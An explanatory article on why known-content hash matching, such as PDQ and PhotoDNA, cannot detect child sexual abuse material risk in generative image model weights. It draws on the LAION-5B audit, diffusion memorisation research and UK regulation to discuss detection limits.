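# Why matching known harmful content fails for generative model weights

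## Known files, trained models and four questions about a model

Known-content matching is how online services find illegal images that someone has already identified. A service computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each file a user uploads and compares it with a hash list, a database of fingerprints of files that human reviewers have confirmed to be illegal or harmful. If the hash is on the list, the service can block the upload and report it without an employee having to look at the picture. The method is mainly used against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which means images or video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child, including AI-generated ones where the law covers them.

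This method does not cover generative image models. Such a model is a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file can make new pictures that no reviewer has seen or added to a list. The file's own fingerprint won't match a list of picture fingerprints either, because the file isn't a picture. A hosting platform, a regulator or a survivor whose abuse images are circulating may want to know whether a model is dangerous. They need other kinds of evidence, and they first need to be clear about what that evidence is meant to show.

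### Why services match hashes

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives the reports that American companies must file about suspected CSAM, keeps one of the large hash lists. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review a file at least three times before its hash is added to the list, and by the end of 2025 NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Its British counterpart, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), began hashing abuse images in 2015. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, its list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, of which 317,101 were new that year.

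Matching suits this material because the same files keep recurring. In 2025, companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were distinct. Videos repeated even more, with 7.3 million distinct ones among 26.3 million. Images of one child's abuse have circulated for twenty years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files that companies submit. Once a reviewer has confirmed such an image, matching can identify its copies, so colleagues don't have to view it again and fewer people see the child's abuse.

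There is also a legal reason. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out who may hold what, mainly under US law. Hotlines and police can hold the images, while AI developers and hosting companies generally can't but can get the hashes. A hash list is therefore almost the only record of the illegal images that an ordinary company can keep. American companies use NCMEC's list voluntarily, but the codes of practice under Britain's Online Safety Act now require services to match hashes.

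IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that altering a single pixel gives an image file a completely different exact, or cryptographic, hash. Perceptual hashes solve much of this problem because they change little when someone resizes, recompresses or lightly edits an image. But both kinds work only if somebody has already found the original.

### How much AI-generated material analysts find

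The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, as Pandey reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 for 2025, which would make the rise 38% instead of 40%. These figures cover only still images. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

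The trend is uneven. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the combined number of AI-generated images and videos grew 14% from 2024 to 2025. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third in 2025 before jumping in 2026, because nearly all of the 2024 items were stills. AI-generated images made up only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025. However, these figures cover only what analysts found and assessed, and the IWF expects the true amount to be much larger because people can keep models and images on offline devices or share them through encrypted channels.

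Report Remove is a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first six months of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the children believed someone had faked. The figure for all of 2025 was 397, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may come from ordinary image editing.

When analysts find an AI-generated image realistic enough to pass for a photograph, the IWF adds it to the hash list like any other, and services can still catch copies of it. But whoever made the image can generate another, which won't match anything on the list.

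### How a diffusion model learns and generates

Most of the image generators at issue are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To a computer a picture is a long list of numbers, and noise is a list of random numbers of the same length. One step of training goes like this:

1. The training program picks an image $x_0$ from the training data, a random noise $\epsilon$ and a random step $t$ between 0 and some maximum $T$.
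2. It mixes the image with the noise. The higher the step, the more noise goes in.
3. The network receives the mixture and predicts the noise.
4. The program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly so as to shrink it.

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within*, give the standard equation for the mixture:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

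The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as $t$ rises. If it is 0.25, the program multiplies the image by 0.5 and the noise by about 0.87, so the image is faint but still there. At the last step, almost none of the image remains.

The error in the fourth step is the denoising loss. Let $\epsilon_W$ stand for the network's prediction with weights $W$, and $p$ for the encoded text that goes with the image. The loss is then the squared distance between predicted and true noise:

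$$L = \lVert \epsilon_W(x_t, t, p) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

Training lowers the average of $L$ over all the images, steps and noises. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) introduced this simple form to replace a more elaborate loss derived from probability theory. The simple form gives less weight to images with very little noise, so training concentrates on the harder, noisier ones, and *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) reports that it works better in practice. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute this loss for any image they have, whether or not it was in the training data, without generating a picture.

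Generating an image, or sampling, runs the process backwards. The program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise in it, removes a little of that noise, and repeats until a clean picture is left. It never looks up a stored picture. Different starting noise gives a different picture, even with the same text, which is why nobody can list a model's outputs in advance.

The text prompt steers all this through a text encoder, a separate network that turns words into numbers. Layers inside the denoising network, called cross-attention layers, let each region of the picture draw on the encoded words. At each step the program in fact makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference between them:

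$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_W(x_t, \varnothing) + \eta\,\bigl(\epsilon_W(x_t, p) - \epsilon_W(x_t, \varnothing)\bigr)$$

With the guidance scale $\eta$ above 1, the picture follows the words more closely, and repeated runs give less varied results.

Stable Diffusion, the best-known downloadable model family, also compresses the images it works on. Training on full-size pictures often took hundreds of days of processor time, according to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which instead adds and removes noise on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. In Stable Diffusion, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes it, one network compresses images into latents, the denoising network works on those, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into a picture.

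### Base models, adapters and open weights

Few people train an image generator from nothing. They take a base model, a general one that a company has already trained, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small collection of images. The popular shortcut is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves the base weights alone and learns a small correction to them, which users store and share as a separate file called an adapter. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted table is

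$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, the rank, is much smaller than $d$ or $k$, and this is where the saving comes from. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 holds a million numbers. At rank 32, $B$ and $A$ together hold 64,000. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yuan and colleagues put a rank-32 adapter at about 25 MB and the full model at about 5 GB, two hundred times as much.

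An adapter works only when a user loads it together with its base model. The base is normally available, which helps anyone inspecting an adapter because they can compare the two. The file somebody uploads to a sharing platform may therefore contain only the difference between a general model and a specialised one, and may be no bigger than a handful of photographs.

How much control a developer keeps over a released model depends on where the weights are. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a closed model. It kept the weights on its own servers and could filter prompts, filter the resulting images and suspend accounts. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion that August with open weights, which anyone could download. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares the two releases. Researchers got some explicit images past DALL-E 2's safeguards, but Kamachee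 and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Stable Diffusion's safeguards were not a substantial barrier, because Stability AI could not enforce the terms of use on private computers and users controlled the content filter, which was separate from the weights.

Offenders who make CSAM still mostly choose open models, according to the IWF. The company that runs a closed model can examine every picture before the user receives it. With an open model, the last chance for anyone other than the user to check is when the model file is transferred, so it matters a good deal what can be learned from the weights.

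### Four questions about a model

Someone who says that a model "contains" CSAM could mean any of four things:

- Training exposure: was a given image, or any image of a given kind, in the training data?
- Memorisation: can the model reproduce a particular training image almost exactly?
- Capability: can the model produce a given kind of image under some input a user could supply?
- Specialisation: did someone fine-tune the model or adapter directly on a given kind of content?

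People run these together constantly, and it leads to bad inferences in both directions.

Exposure happens. Kale and colleagues cite investigations that found CSAM in datasets behind popular models. In 2025, NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's AI services, which had detected suspected CSAM in training datasets. Hash matching still works at this stage because a training dataset consists of ordinary image files, which a developer can check against a list. But this requires access to the dataset, and someone who has only the weights has no image files to check.

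A model can be trained on an image without memorising it. A 5 GB model trained on a billion images, for example, has five bytes of weights per image, about enough to store a five-letter word, so it can't reproduce most of the images. It could still store a few nearly whole by storing less about the rest, so the average doesn't show whether the model memorised any particular image. If a model reproduces a distinctive photograph almost exactly, the photograph was almost certainly in its training data, but it may have been there even if the model can't reproduce it.

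A model can generate kinds of images that were not in its training data. Kale and colleagues trained models on some pictures of blond people and other pictures of people in glasses. No picture showed both, but the models could generate blond people in glasses. A model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content from separate, lawful pictures might combine them in the same way. A developer who removed every abuse image from a dataset would therefore still not know whether the resulting model was safe.

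Specialisation describes what somebody did to a model. The IWF has found adapters that offenders trained on images of known victims, and in December 2025 its analysts counted 202 models on offer in a single forum, some of them built to reproduce the likeness of identified children. The base model under such an adapter may never have been trained on images of those victims. A specialised adapter can also have poor capability if its training went badly, while a general base model that nobody tuned for abuse imagery can still produce it by combining what it learned in training. British law now makes it a crime to adapt a model to create CSAM or to distribute such a model, as Pandey notes, so a platform reviewing an uploaded adapter has reason to check for specialisation even before it assesses the quality of the images.

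## How perceptual hashing recognises a known image

A service that uses perceptual hashes measures how far the upload's hash is from each hash on the list. If any is close enough, the service treats the upload as a copy, even if none is identical. Meta publishes the code for one such hash, PDQ, which turns a photo into 256 bits.

### From a picture to 256 bits

Meta released PDQ in August 2019, when the company was still called Facebook, along with a hash for videos. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), its engineers drew on their experience of detecting abuse across billions of posts, and the company hoped that others would use the tools too. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* illustrates how PDQ works:

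1. The program shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. It throws away the colour and keeps the brightness of each pixel, which is a weighted sum of red (0.299), green (0.587) and blue (0.114).
3. It blurs the result and shrinks it again, to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
4. It applies a frequency transform, the discrete cosine transform, and keeps a grid of 16 by 16 numbers.
5. It finds the median of these 256 numbers and writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

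The frequency transform needs some explaining. Any grid of brightness values is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. A broad wave might make the left half of the picture lighter than the right, while fine waves carry details such as hair or the grain of a table. The transform calculates how much of each wave the picture contains. If $A_{ij}$ is the brightness in row $i$ and column $j$ of the 64 by 64 grid, then

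$$B_{uv} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=0}^{63}\sum_{j=0}^{63} A_{ij}\,\cos\frac{\pi u(2i+1)}{128}\,\cos\frac{\pi v(2j+1)}{128}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of half-waves that fit down and across the picture. PDQ uses only the values from 1 to 16, so it keeps the broad patterns and drops the fine ones. Resizing and recompression mostly disturb fine detail, so they flip few bits of the hash.

The formula also explains why two other common edits barely change the hash. If someone brightens the whole picture by adding the same amount to every $A_{ij}$, the added brightness cancels for any $u$ of 1 or more, because the cosines sum to zero over the grid, and $B_{uv}$ stays the same. If someone raises the contrast by multiplying every brightness value by 1.2, all 256 numbers and their median grow by the same factor, so the same numbers stay above the median. In practice, a few bits may still flip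 because of rounding or because parts of the picture have become completely black or white.

PDQ also gives each picture a quality score based on how much its brightness varies. A photograph of a blank wall has almost no broad pattern, so the bits of its hash depend mostly on noise. A service can ignore hashes with low scores. For video, Meta offers a version that hashes individual frames and compares two videos by how many similar frames they share.

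### Counting the bits that differ

To see how the comparison works, suppose that the transform produced eight numbers instead of 256. The values here are invented:

| Picture | Numbers after the transform | Median | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41, 7, −12, −3, 18, −25, −9, 2 | −0.5 | 11001001 |
| Recompressed copy | 40, 8, −11, 1, 17, −26, −8, −1 | 0 | 11011000 |
| Unrelated picture | 14, −22, 30, −6, 5, 11, −19, −2 | 1.5 | 10101100 |

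Recompression changed all eight numbers but flipped only two bits. Both bits came from numbers that were already close to the median (−3 and 2). A number like 41 would have to change much more before its bit flipped.

The Hamming distance between two strings of bits is the number of positions at which they differ. The original's hash is at distance 2 from its copy's and 4 from the unrelated picture's. Two pictures usually match if their full PDQ hashes are at distance 31 or less, so a copy's hash can differ from the original's in up to 12% of its bits and still match.

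A threshold of 31 looks extremely safe if the bits of a hash behave like coin tosses. Two random 256-bit strings differ at each position with probability ½, so their distance averages 128, with a variance of 256 × ½ × ½ = 64 and a standard deviation of 8. The threshold is 97 bits below the average, or about 12 standard deviations. The chance that two random strings are that close is about 1 in $10^{37}$. A service could compare a billion uploads with a list as long as NCMEC's, which has 12.1 million hashes, and expect no accidental matches.

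The hashes of real pictures collide more often than this because real pictures aren't random. Portraits tend to have a face in the middle, landscapes have a bright sky above darker ground, and scanned documents have dark lines on a white page. Pictures with the same layout share many of the broad patterns that PDQ measures. The bits of a hash also depend on one another, so the 256 bits carry less information than 256 independent random bits would.

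To see how much this could matter, suppose the bits came in 64 groups of four, and the four bits in each group were always equal. Unrelated pictures would still be 128 bits apart on average, but the standard deviation would double to 16. The chance of a distance of 31 or less would rise to about 4 in 100 billion, so comparing a billion uploads with 12.1 million hashes would produce around 460,000 accidental matches. This example isn't an estimate for PDQ, but it shows that a calculation based on coin tosses can't give a hash's false positive rate. Someone has to measure the rate on the kinds of pictures people really upload.

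A higher threshold catches more heavily altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. Research in 2026 found collisions, meaning different images with matching hashes, in hash functions that companies already use. A match is strong evidence, but it is sensible to have someone who may lawfully view the image confirm it before taking serious action.

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009, does the same job as PDQ and is the older and better-known system for finding CSAM. Unlike Meta, Microsoft has not published its algorithm, but it lets approved organisations use PhotoDNA as an online service.

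### Searching a training set

LAION-5B is the best-known training set that researchers have checked against hash lists. The non-profit LAION compiled it from the public web, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Each of its about 5.8 billion entries has a link to an image, a caption and computed information, such as an estimate of whether the image is sexually explicit. The images themselves stay on the websites where LAION's software found them, so anyone training a model on the dataset has to download them.

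David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, audited LAION-5B in the autumn of 2023. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), he combined PhotoDNA with cryptographic hashes, a search for similar images and a machine-learning classifier, partly because he wasn't legally allowed to look for the images and view them himself. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse content.

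Thiel explained the procedure in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. He sent image links to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images. By default the service accepted about five links a second. Checking all of LAION-5B at that rate would have taken about 37 years, so he began with the entries that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be explicit. When PhotoDNA reported a match, he passed the link to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose analysts are allowed to view such images, and they confirmed or rejected the match. Thiel used the confirmed images to search for more, so an undetected false match would have misdirected that search.

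Thiel searched for more images using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images so that images with similar subjects get similar lists. Two photographs of different dogs in different poses would have similar embeddings, but their PDQ hashes would probably be about as far apart as those of any two pictures. LAION supplied embeddings with its dataset, so Thiel could look up the nearest neighbours of each confirmed image. In one segment of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 PhotoDNA matches led to 2,773 further results. Thiel also ran such candidates through PhotoDNA.

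To find images that might be CSAM but weren't on any list, Thiel used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation. The classifier estimates how likely an image is to be CSAM, and he sent the highest-scoring links to C3P. Finally, NCMEC gave him cryptographic hashes of known images, which he compared with hashes already in LAION's metadata. This could find only exact copies, but there were some among LAION's billions of entries.

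The audit identified 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Both numbers probably understate how much CSAM LAION-5B once linked to. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, and he expected links to CSAM to die faster than others because websites take it down. Hash lists are incomplete, and the software that rated entries as explicit made mistakes. Thiel's gut feeling was that the true number could be two to five times what he found.

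Thiel's result concerns the dataset, and connecting it to a particular model requires further evidence. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B. To know whether a model was exposed to a given image, an investigator would need to know which entries the developer used and whether the links still worked when the developer downloaded the data. Thiel could do the audit only because LAION had published its dataset, and most developers don't release their training data.

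### Cleaning the dataset

LAION withdrew LAION-5B as soon as it learned of the audit. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries. LAION (2024) had asked C3P, the IWF and Thiel for hashes of known images and links. C3P supplied about 14 million hashes, which matched 1,129 links; the IWF supplied 2.2 million, which matched 18; and Thiel supplied 3,114 from his audit, which matched 1,714. Some links matched more than one set, so the total was 2,236 different links, or about one in every 2.6 million entries.

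LAION did this without opening any suspect links. It had already computed cryptographic hashes for the dataset's images in early 2023, after researchers showed that someone could tamper with a dataset of links by replacing the images behind them. The hashes let LAION's users check that a downloaded image was still the original. A year later, LAION could compare the same hashes directly with the lists from C3P and the IWF.

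If LAION had removed only the 2,236 suspect links, anyone comparing the old and new datasets would have had a directory of suspected CSAM, a problem Thiel had worried about. LAION therefore removed about 65 million entries from one version of the new dataset and 176 million from a stricter one, so the suspect links are a tiny share of what is missing.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to CSAM known to C3P and the IWF, and argues that this figure refutes claims of many thousands. Its first reason is that many of the links must be dead by now. That is true, but a developer who downloaded the images in 2022 could have received pictures that have since disappeared.

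The bound also depends on exact matching, and websites often resize and recompress images, which changes their hashes. If each of the 1,714 matches with Thiel's hashes was a separate link, at least 1,400 of his 3,114 hashes matched nothing, possibly because some files had changed slightly between the day LAION computed its hashes and the day of the audit. Hash lists also omit images that nobody has reported yet. LAION's count is good evidence that it removed the exact copies it could identify, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how much CSAM the original dataset linked to.

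Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Deleting a link from LAION-5B does not affect models that are already trained. For future models, checking the training images takes less effort than the alternatives. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out all known CSAM while assembling the dataset if it had worked with a child safety organisation.

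Some companies now check their training data. Amazon, for example, made 1.1 million reports to NCMEC in 2025. This number of reports can't be compared directly with the 3,226 suspected instances in LAION-5B, but it does suggest that the problem extends well beyond one public dataset from 2022. Outsiders could examine LAION-5B themselves, but for a company's private training data they depend on what the company finds and chooses to disclose.

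### Why a newly generated picture doesn't match

PDQ's 256-bit hash records only where a picture is light and where it is dark, not what the picture shows. A newly generated picture can therefore show the same kind of abuse as thousands of listed ones and match none of them. A photograph of a sailing boat might have a hash closer to that of a listed image than the new picture's hash is.

Under the coin-toss model, a new picture would be roughly 128 bits from a typical hash on the list. Even the nearest of the 12.1 million hashes would usually be around 86 bits away, far above the threshold of 31. Real pictures would sometimes come closer because they share layouts. Any match would still be an accident, and would be no more likely if the picture was illegal. Matching would reliably catch a generated image only if the model had reproduced a listed picture almost exactly.

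PDQ recognises known images well because it ignores what a picture is about. Raising the distance threshold doesn't help it find new abuse images. A threshold high enough to include them would also match a great many innocent pictures.

Before matching can stop a new image, somebody has to find and report it, reviewers have to confirm that it is illegal, and the hash has to reach the services that use the list. Until then, copies can spread freely. This delay has always existed for photographs too, but abusers had to commit or find a new offence to get a new photograph, whereas an image generator can give them a new image in seconds.

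Hash matching still helps to block further copies of a known image, which matters a great deal to someone whose classmates are passing round a fake nude picture of them. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, told platforms to have hash matching in place by 30 September 2026 to stop the sharing of illegal intimate images, including explicit deepfakes. A platform without it has to prove that it curbs these images in some other way.

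### Ofcom's rules for images nobody has listed

The British rules now go beyond known images. In 2025, Ofcom consulted on additions to its codes of practice under the Online Safety Act, and on 16 November 2026 it updated its *Statement* (2025) with its final decisions. More services, including pornography sites where users share content, will have to match uploads against lists of known CSAM. Certain services will also have to use technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images.

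Detecting unseen images requires a classifier that judges what a picture shows, as Thorn's did in the audit of LAION-5B. This is much harder than recognising a copy. A hash match points to a particular file that reviewers have already confirmed, whereas a classifier scores a picture that no reviewer has assessed. It may mistake a young-looking adult for a child, or an ordinary family photo for an illegal image, so a high score is a reason to have someone review the picture and should not count as a finding that it is illegal.

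*UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically because it had a high degree of confidence only in detection tools for CSAM images. Ofcom will consult next spring on using such technology against a broader range of harms.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) says that the government laid the measures before Parliament on the day Ofcom announced them. If Parliament approves them, they will take effect in February 2027. The duty to look for unseen CSAM will cover only what users share publicly on large platforms, as Martin notes, so it will not cover a picture that someone generates at home and keeps or sends in a private chat. Ofcom said that it has no power under the Act to regulate people's devices, so it could not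 require phones and computers to scan images before encrypting them.

Ofcom has a separate power to order a company to use accredited software to search private messages for CSAM. The government's accuracy standards for such software came into force only in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools.

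## Why a weights file gives a hash nothing to match

Every match described so far compared one picture with another. A platform that hosts models receives weights files instead, which are tables of numbers like 0.0132 and −0.2071. PDQ starts by shrinking a picture, and a weights file contains no picture to shrink. A program could draw the weights as grey dots and hash the drawing, but that hash would reflect only how the drawing looks, so it wouldn't match the hash of any photograph used in training.

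### What one training image does to the weights

A training image affects a model only through the small adjustment that follows each measurement of the denoising loss $L$:

$$W \leftarrow W - \gamma\,\nabla_W L$$

Here $\nabla_W L$ is the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight affects the loss, and $\gamma$ is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. Each image adjusts nearly every weight in the network. In practice the program averages the adjustments from a batch of images before applying them.

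Suppose one image raised a certain weight by 0.3 and another lowered it by 0.1. The finished file reflects only the net change of 0.2, which could also have come from changes of 0.5 and −0.3. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) describes every weight as "causally entangled with every training sample". An investigator therefore can't extract a block of weights and decode it into a particular photograph.

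Running the model may still reproduce a photograph from its training data, because millions of weights together can store an image that no single weight contains. The size of the file limits how many photographs can be recovered this way.

### Less than one byte per image

The denoising network in the early versions of Stable Diffusion has about 860 million weights, and its developers trained it on roughly two billion images. At two bytes per weight, that gives

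$$\frac{860{,}000{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes}}{2{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ images}} = 0.86 \text{ bytes per image}$$

The earlier figure of five bytes per image came from dividing a whole 5 GB download by a round one billion images. The download is larger than the denoising network because it also contains the text encoder and the decoder, and it often stores each number in four bytes.

The weights amount to 0.86 bytes per training image, or just under seven bits. Seven bits are enough to label at most 128 different pictures, and a PDQ hash takes 256 bits. The weights therefore don't have room for the hashes of all the training images, let alone the images themselves.

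The weights could still hold some of the training images. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512 by 512 picture to 16,384 numbers, or 32,768 bytes at two bytes each. If the denoising network only stored such pictures, it could hold about 52,000, or one in every 38,000 training images. It couldn't then generate images, but 300 pictures would take up less than 1% of the space. Researchers have recovered near-copies of some training images by sampling.

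### Two models that never saw the same face

Limited storage capacity only partly explains why models don't copy their training images. Small research models often have more than enough capacity to store theirs and still generate new images. This is surprising, because a model that met its training objective perfectly would only reproduce images it was trained on.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why. Given a noisy picture $x_t$, the guess at the clean picture that minimises the denoising loss is a weighted average of the training images $x_i$:

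$$\hat{x}_0 = \sum_i w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)}\right)$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the noisy picture started out as training image $i$. Early in sampling, many images contribute to the average. Once the picture drifts a little towards one of them, that image's weight rises, which pulls the picture closer to it. By the end, one weight is nearly 1 and the output is a training image. So anything new in a model's pictures comes from its failure to minimise the loss completely.

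In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues showed that diffusion models can stop reproducing their training images as the training set grows. They removed duplicates from a collection of celebrity photographs and trained pairs of networks on two sets of faces with no image in common. They gave both networks in each pair the same starting noise. With 1 to 100 training images in each set, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training images but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled any image in either set.

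The network had 7.6 million weights, and each training image was 80 by 80 pixels, or 6,400 in all. It had 76,000 weights per image when trained on 100 images, but only 76 per image when trained on 100,000. It stopped copying its training images at roughly the point where it had too few weights to store them, though results from one network size can't establish a general rule.

If two models with separate training data can generate the same face, a generated face doesn't show which data its model was trained on. A picture that merely resembles somebody's photograph is therefore weak evidence that the photograph was in the training set, though a near-exact copy of a distinctive photograph is stronger evidence.

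These pictures were small and limited in subject, mostly centred faces, although Kadkhodaie and colleagues also ran tests on bedrooms. Their explanation is that the networks are predisposed to build pictures from wave patterns that follow the contours of objects. The networks did much worse when the researchers scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way, which separated neighbouring pixels. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports further support for this explanation in convolutional networks, which process a picture through small sliding windows. Transformers, which many newer image generators use, did not appear to have the same predisposition. The explanation may therefore apply only to convolutional networks, even if other kinds of network also generalise.

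### New pictures from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli explain more mechanically where the new pictures come from. A convolutional network computes each pixel of its output from a limited area around that pixel, and it applies the same rules everywhere in the picture. They worked out the best denoiser under these two restrictions. It still pulls the picture towards training images, but it does so patch by patch, and distant patches can be pulled towards different images. A patch from the corner of one training image can also end up in the middle of the output. The result is a mosaic in which each pixel comes from the centre of the training patch that best fits its surroundings.

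The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. An unrestricted denoiser could produce only those two. A denoiser limited to patches of 3 by 3 pixels could produce any black-and-white picture in which most of the nine pixels in each patch have the same colour as the middle one. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, since at least six of the nine pixels match the middle one, but a lone black pixel on white does not. The number of pictures that can be produced from these two training images therefore grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

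Kamb and Ganguli's theory is a formula, so they could run it and a trained network from the same noise and compare the results picture by picture. They measured agreement with $r^2$, for which 1 is a perfect prediction. For the best version of the theory on each of four datasets, the median was between 0.94 and 0.96. The theory also predicted some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in sampling, the patches are only about five pixels wide, so a leg starts to form in one part of the picture without any information about how many legs there already are.

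All of these were tiny pictures without text prompts. Many real generators also have attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence one another and so break the theory's main assumption. On a network with attention, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 for a theory in which the network only copies. Much of what the attention layers do remains unexplained.

A mosaic can contain fragments of many training images without sharing the overall layout of any of them. PDQ compares only layouts, so it would miss the fragments even if they all came from listed images.

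### Copying starts late

The length of training also affects memorisation. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale face images, each 32 by 32 pixels, and checked the outputs during training. They counted an output as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

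In the main experiment, picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image. With 1,024 images, that is about 300,000 steps, so stopping between 100,000 and 300,000 steps could yield good pictures without copies. With 8,192 images, copying would start only after about 2.5 million steps. These figures imply that with fewer than about 330 images, copying starts before picture quality levels off.

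Copying starts later when the training set is larger, even when the network has seen each image equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using the whole training set at every step. Their explanation is that a network first learns the smooth, broad features that any large sample of faces shares. The sharp features that distinguish individual training images take much longer to learn, and longer still when there are more images.

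The networks had between 1 and 16 million weights, far fewer than Stable Diffusion, and most of the experiments used a simpler training procedure than developers normally use. With the usual procedure, on artificial data, both stages still appeared, but much sooner. The figure of 300 steps is therefore not grounds for clearing a commercial model. The pattern is a reason to worry about models fine-tuned for a long time on a few dozen pictures, although Bonnaire and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch and did not test adapters.

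### Which image is responsible?

If a new picture draws on many training images, removing any one of them may make no difference to it. Dai and Gifford tested this. Retraining a model once for every omitted image would take far too much computation, so they built models out of several smaller networks, each trained on a different part of the data, and averaged their predictions. To remove an image's influence, they switched off every network trained on it and generated the picture again from the same noise.

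Dai and Gifford built 24 of these models, with training sets of 256 to 162,770 images, and found that the largest change they could cause to an output by omitting an image shrank as the training set grew. The same happened when they omitted all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. For one output, the closest training image was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones. When they removed all of Jones's works from the training set of 50,000 artworks, the model still generated almost the same picture.

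Because the averaged models are unusual, Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 ordinary models on handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time. They saw the same decline as the training set grew from 256 to 1,024 images. They acknowledge that a model trained on a vast dataset can still produce an occasional near-copy. Their test removed only one image, person or artist at a time. Removing every image of a certain kind could change the outputs greatly, so the finding does not support a claim that abuse images in a training set had no effect.

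### Hash lists of model files

A platform can still hash the model file. If investigators establish that someone optimised a model to make CSAM, they can add the file's cryptographic hash to a list, and platforms can refuse any upload with the same hash. Kale and colleagues report that some companies already do this. According to Thorn's progress reports, one company uses Thorn's list to block models. Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, said in July 2024 that it kept hashes of the models it had removed for breaking its child safety policies so that users couldn't upload them again.

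The check takes little computation and is very unlikely to flag the wrong file. The platform doesn't have to run the model, so nobody risks generating an illegal picture. The check also catches the most common kind of re-upload, in which someone posts a file exactly as they downloaded it.

Matching a weights file by its hash finds only exact copies, and people often change model files for ordinary reasons. Converting a file from four bytes per number to two halves its size and rounds 0.1234567 to about 0.1235. The model's pictures hardly change, but the file's hash changes completely. Further training alters nearly every weight, and so does merging, which blends two models into one. In each case, the new file's hash isn't on any list.

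Kale and colleagues therefore want model hashes that survive minor modifications, as perceptual hashes such as PDQ do for pictures. This is harder for models because a small change to the weights can turn a general base model into one specialised in abuse imagery, whereas a slightly altered photograph still shows the same thing. A hash loose enough to ignore fine-tuning might treat the two models as the same.

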